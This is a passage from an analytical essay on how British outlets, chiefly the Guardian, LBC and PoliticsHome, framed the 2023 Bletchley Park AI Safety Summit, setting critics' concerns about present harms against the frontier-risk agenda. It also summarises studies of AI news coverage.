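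The signatories objected to both the summit's guest list and its subject. They wrote that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and that it was "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers from systems whose makers "now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harm were people fired by an algorithm, or marked down by one for a loan because of their postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or "discredited predictive policing". They argued that tackling these harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

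The complaint about the guest list weakened somewhat a day later, when the government published the names, which included Mozilla and AI Now. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, conceded in PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that there had been "some listening", but he still thought a prime minister interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people.

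On the first morning, Amnesty International UK made the complaint more specific. Damini Satija, head of the organisation's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. Satija said the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly subjected disabled people to fraud investigations in an earlier British experiment. Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for fraudulent child benefit claims, and the people it harmed were still waiting for justice. This criticism is harder to answer than a general charge of neglect, because the host government itself used the technology Amnesty was criticising.

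Kamala Harris, one of the summit's most senior guests, also helped the critics' case. In a speech on AI in London on the first day, she discussed regulating existing models as well as more advanced ones. Politico, in a headline listed in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, quoted her question "Existential to who?" and presented the speech as a call to focus on near-term risks. An AI system that wrongly stops someone's benefits, for example, may be catastrophic for that person even though it doesn't threaten humanity.

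The complaint came from the right as well as from unions and rights groups. On ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative supporters, Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, called the attention to existential risk "a waste of time", but granted that raising the profile of safety among researchers was a noble aim. By contrast, Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that several of the Chinese academics attending had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against existential risk than the Declaration contained.

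### The case for a separate meeting

Before the summit, PoliticsHome published an article putting the government's case. The writer argued that AI "does not stop at national borders" and that governments had no shared understanding of frontier risks or of what to do about them. To show the urgency, the writer cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had told the US Senate that systems expected in 2024 could be open to misuse "on a grand scale". The division of labour behind this argument is sensible, because a national regulator can deal with a bank's biased loan algorithm, but no country can protect itself alone from a weapon that someone designs with a foreign model. In its report on the open letter, Computer Weekly printed Sunak's version of the argument, that a first international statement on the risks would give governments a basis for acting later.

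The argument depends on the other forums addressing present harms, and the critics had reason to doubt that they would. The government had left bias and discrimination largely to domestic policy. One domestic measure that autumn was a data protection bill, which ministers' notes described as "co-designed with industry, for industry", according to Connected by Data. The Open Rights Group called it the "Data Grab Bill" and said it would make it harder for people to object to how others used their data. On the other hand, Donelan indicated during the summit that the government would not announce an AI bill that month. Frontier risk had taken over the summit's agenda, but it had not displaced present harms in legislation, because ministers were not proposing an AI law on either.

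*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to an editorial in which Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that people should care about both kinds of risk, since they are connected and good regulation has to deal with both. His main principle, taken from ordinary risk management, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to Kuszynski but a weaker one to the open letter, whose signatories were arguing about how to divide the time at a two-day meeting.

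Some sceptics thought the summit's result was better than its plan. Connected by Data noted that the Declaration addressed existing uses and harms before frontier AI, and that the Financial Times had welcomed a "move towards the mundane". Ciaran Martin wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "doomer-ism" had dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all". But the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee still asked the government to treat near-term problems as urgently as frontier ones.

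### News, analysis and comment in the Guardian

A few articles are too small a sample to measure a newspaper's coverage, but they can be compared on four points: the headline or opening, the main source, the risks mentioned first and the critics named.

Stacey and Milmo's first-day report on the Declaration opened with the news that Britain, the United States, the EU, Australia and China had agreed that AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". They quoted the Declaration first, then Sunak, Donelan and Elon Musk. Musk doubted that anyone could control something far smarter than the smartest human. They called the agreement a diplomatic success for Sunak and described the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sharing a stage with China's Wu Zhaohui.

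Stacey and Milmo went beyond the government's account, writing that there was little agreement on what global rules might look like or who should draw them up. Some British officials had hoped that other countries would strengthen Britain's taskforce so that it could test new models from around the world, but Raimondo instead announced a separate American institute. Stacey and Milmo questioned whether the diplomacy had worked, but not whether the summit had the right subject. They mentioned existing systems only when reporting Harris's speech and the EU's planned rules on technologies such as facial recognition, and they quoted no union or campaign group.

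The Guardian also published the other argument, in a 31 October analysis by Johana Bhuiyan headlined "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business". Bhuiyan's sources included Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit. In the passage that EPIC (2023) reproduced, Schroeder objected to the idea that consumer protection and innovation conflict, an idea that had become established because tech leaders' views got so much attention.

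Bhuiyan's headline fits some companies better than others. Talk of extreme risk may well have helped firms that wanted governments to see them as the responsible experts, but Meta wanted less of it. Martin wrote that Meta had promoted the optimistic view "in force" at Bletchley Park, through Clegg and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. On the eve of the summit, the Guardian carried one article about how apocalyptic talk served business and another about an executive from one of the largest technology businesses complaining about it.

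Rafael Behr and Chris Stokel-Walker both wrote about the summit on the opinion pages, Stokel-Walker under a headline that included the words "look closer and alarm bells start ringing". The letter's organisers kept a log of coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), in which all three Guardian links lead to comment pieces. The last, from 16 November, ran under a headline that Sunak's plan "has no teeth". The log also lists a Financial Times exclusive on the letter, news stories from the Daily Mail, BBC News and Sky News, and an appearance by Connected by Data on the BBC's six and ten o'clock television bulletins. It omits Bhuiyan's analysis and may also have missed a Guardian news story, but the Guardian seems to have covered the criticism mainly as opinion, while several rivals, including the right-wing Daily Mail, covered it as news.

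Nimo Omer and Milmo both wrote verdicts after the summit, and Milmo explained why the "vanity jamboree" had succeeded. The Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, was less impressed and ran the headline "AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are".

The article Farah co-wrote belongs with the news reports. Like Stacey and Milmo's later piece, it began with a powerful participant, and the critics it named were from the frontier side of the debate. Unlike that piece, it treated the summit as a contest between a company and governments. The print version, *Clegg likens AI uproar to 80s 'moral panic' over video games* (Milmo, Stacey and Farah, 2023), described Clegg as "firing a warning shot" at politicians and regulators. The print headline has "uproar" instead of the website's "clamour", but "clamour" also appears in the article's first sentence.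 The slightly dismissive tone therefore came from the text as well as the headline, although an editor could have changed either.

### Clegg on Tuesday and Clegg on Wednesday

On the morning of 1 November, the Guardian's print edition carried Clegg's comparison of AI to video games, and Clegg appeared on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. The radio station LBC reported the interview under the headline *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023). Clegg said that industry and government had to work together "right now" on the part generative AI would play in the following year's elections. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right" and put bias, disinformation and deepfakes in the first of several "buckets of risks".

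The Guardian reported Clegg playing down forecasts of superhuman machines, while LBC reported him raising the alarm about election deepfakes. He could have held both views at once, so he need not have changed his mind overnight. Timing explains some of the difference, because the interview LBC used had not yet taken place when the Guardian's reporters wrote their story. LBC's reporters could have mentioned the video games but did not.

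Clegg also told Today that "proximate challenges" were at risk of being "crowded out" by speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions. The open letter's signatories had written something very similar two days earlier, but they disagreed with Clegg about power. Clegg wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than micromanage the technology by statute, which would have left Meta free to keep releasing its models. The signatories also wanted rules on those uses, but they thought a few companies already had too much influence. If the Guardian had quoted a trade unionist, readers could have seen that Clegg shared one of the unions' complaints.

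According to Connected by Data's list of events, Clegg spoke on 31 October at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London around the summit and open to groups not invited to Bletchley Park. He probably made the remarks about video games there.

In the American magazine Fortune, Hogg used "fears" in his headline, a more neutral word than "clamour" or "uproar". He set Clegg against Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, presenting the dispute as one between people who had built or sold AI.

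### Outlets that began with the critics

PoliticsHome's article about Sunak's planned conversation with Musk took its headline from a critic. It first quoted Tania Duarte, co-founder of We and AI, a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI. Duarte talked about Musk's record at X, where he had fired hundreds of content moderators, and partly blamed "media interest" for the habit of treating a few men as the "godfathers" of AI. PoliticsHome also published a Savanta poll in which 55% of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Politicians from both main parties defended talking to Musk, though the Labour politician expected the event to be "sycophantic".

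The left-wing Morning Star went further. Its report, *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a 'missed opportunity'*, began with the trade unions and rights groups that said the government had excluded them. It took its headline from the campaigners' press release, changing only the last few words. The newspaper thus adopted the campaign's whole framing, much as a newspaper that opens with an executive's speech adopts some of the executive's.

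| Article | Headline or opening | Main source | First risk | Critics named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian on Clegg | AI alarm likened to a "moral panic" | Clegg | Unspecified fears about AI | Russell, Leahy |
| Guardian on the Declaration | Countries agree AI may be catastrophic | The Declaration | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI | No campaigners; Musk warns about control |
| LBC on Clegg | AI could interfere with elections | Clegg | Election interference | None |
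| PoliticsHome on Musk | Interview is "depressing" | Duarte | Disinformation on X | Duarte, Stilgoe and others |

The two Guardian reports have more in common with each other than with the PoliticsHome article, but the articles differ in subject as well as framing. A reporter covering a declaration by governments will naturally quote governments. The fairest comparison is between the Guardian's and LBC's coverage of Clegg, where the main difference is which of his remarks came first.

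### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to measure how the British press covered the summit, but research on AI coverage more generally gives some idea of what was normal.

British journalists had long relied on the industry in covering AI. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined six mainstream outlets over eight months and found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. It also found that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. An article that opens with a Meta executive fits that pattern, though by 2023 the executive was playing down the technology's dangers rather than advertising a product.

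The tone of coverage became darker after the release of ChatGPT. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation by Horváthová (2025), cites an analysis by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, accounting for 248 headlines (37%). Horváthová, who declares left-wing politics and a distrust of corporate power, examines how British newspapers wrote about AI as a threat to human existence. The dissertation is a close reading of selected articles published up to the end of May 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit.

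The largest recent dataset includes the summit period but does not report it separately. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses 31,252 online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model was used to find the 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories. In Britain, 38.0% of the articles covered malicious use, 36.8% social, economic and environmental harm, 21.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 18.4% misinformation. Only 10.8% covered over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, though this was the highest share among the six countries.

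These figures don't show whether the press favoured frontier risk or present harm, because the categories mix the two. "Malicious use" includes ordinary disinformation as well as cyberattacks, and the category for safety failures covers both a chatbot that is easy to trick and a system that might escape human control. The sample is also skewed. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so The Times and the Financial Times are probably under-represented.

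*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled news organisations across 27 countries and found that they were more concerned with tangible, present risks than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures tend to stress. Existential risk ranked fourth of six categories in Europe and fifth elsewhere. If British coverage followed the European pattern, the Guardian's summit news gave frontier risk more prominence than the press usually gave it, most likely because the reporters were following the government's agenda.

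An outlet's politics was a poor guide to how it framed the summit. Roe and Perkins found no strong left-right divide in 2023, although Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that left-leaning British outlets stressed discrimination, bias and privacy while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. Writers for ConservativeHome and the Morning Star both objected to the summit's agenda, and the left-leaning Guardian led its news report with catastrophic risk and diplomacy.
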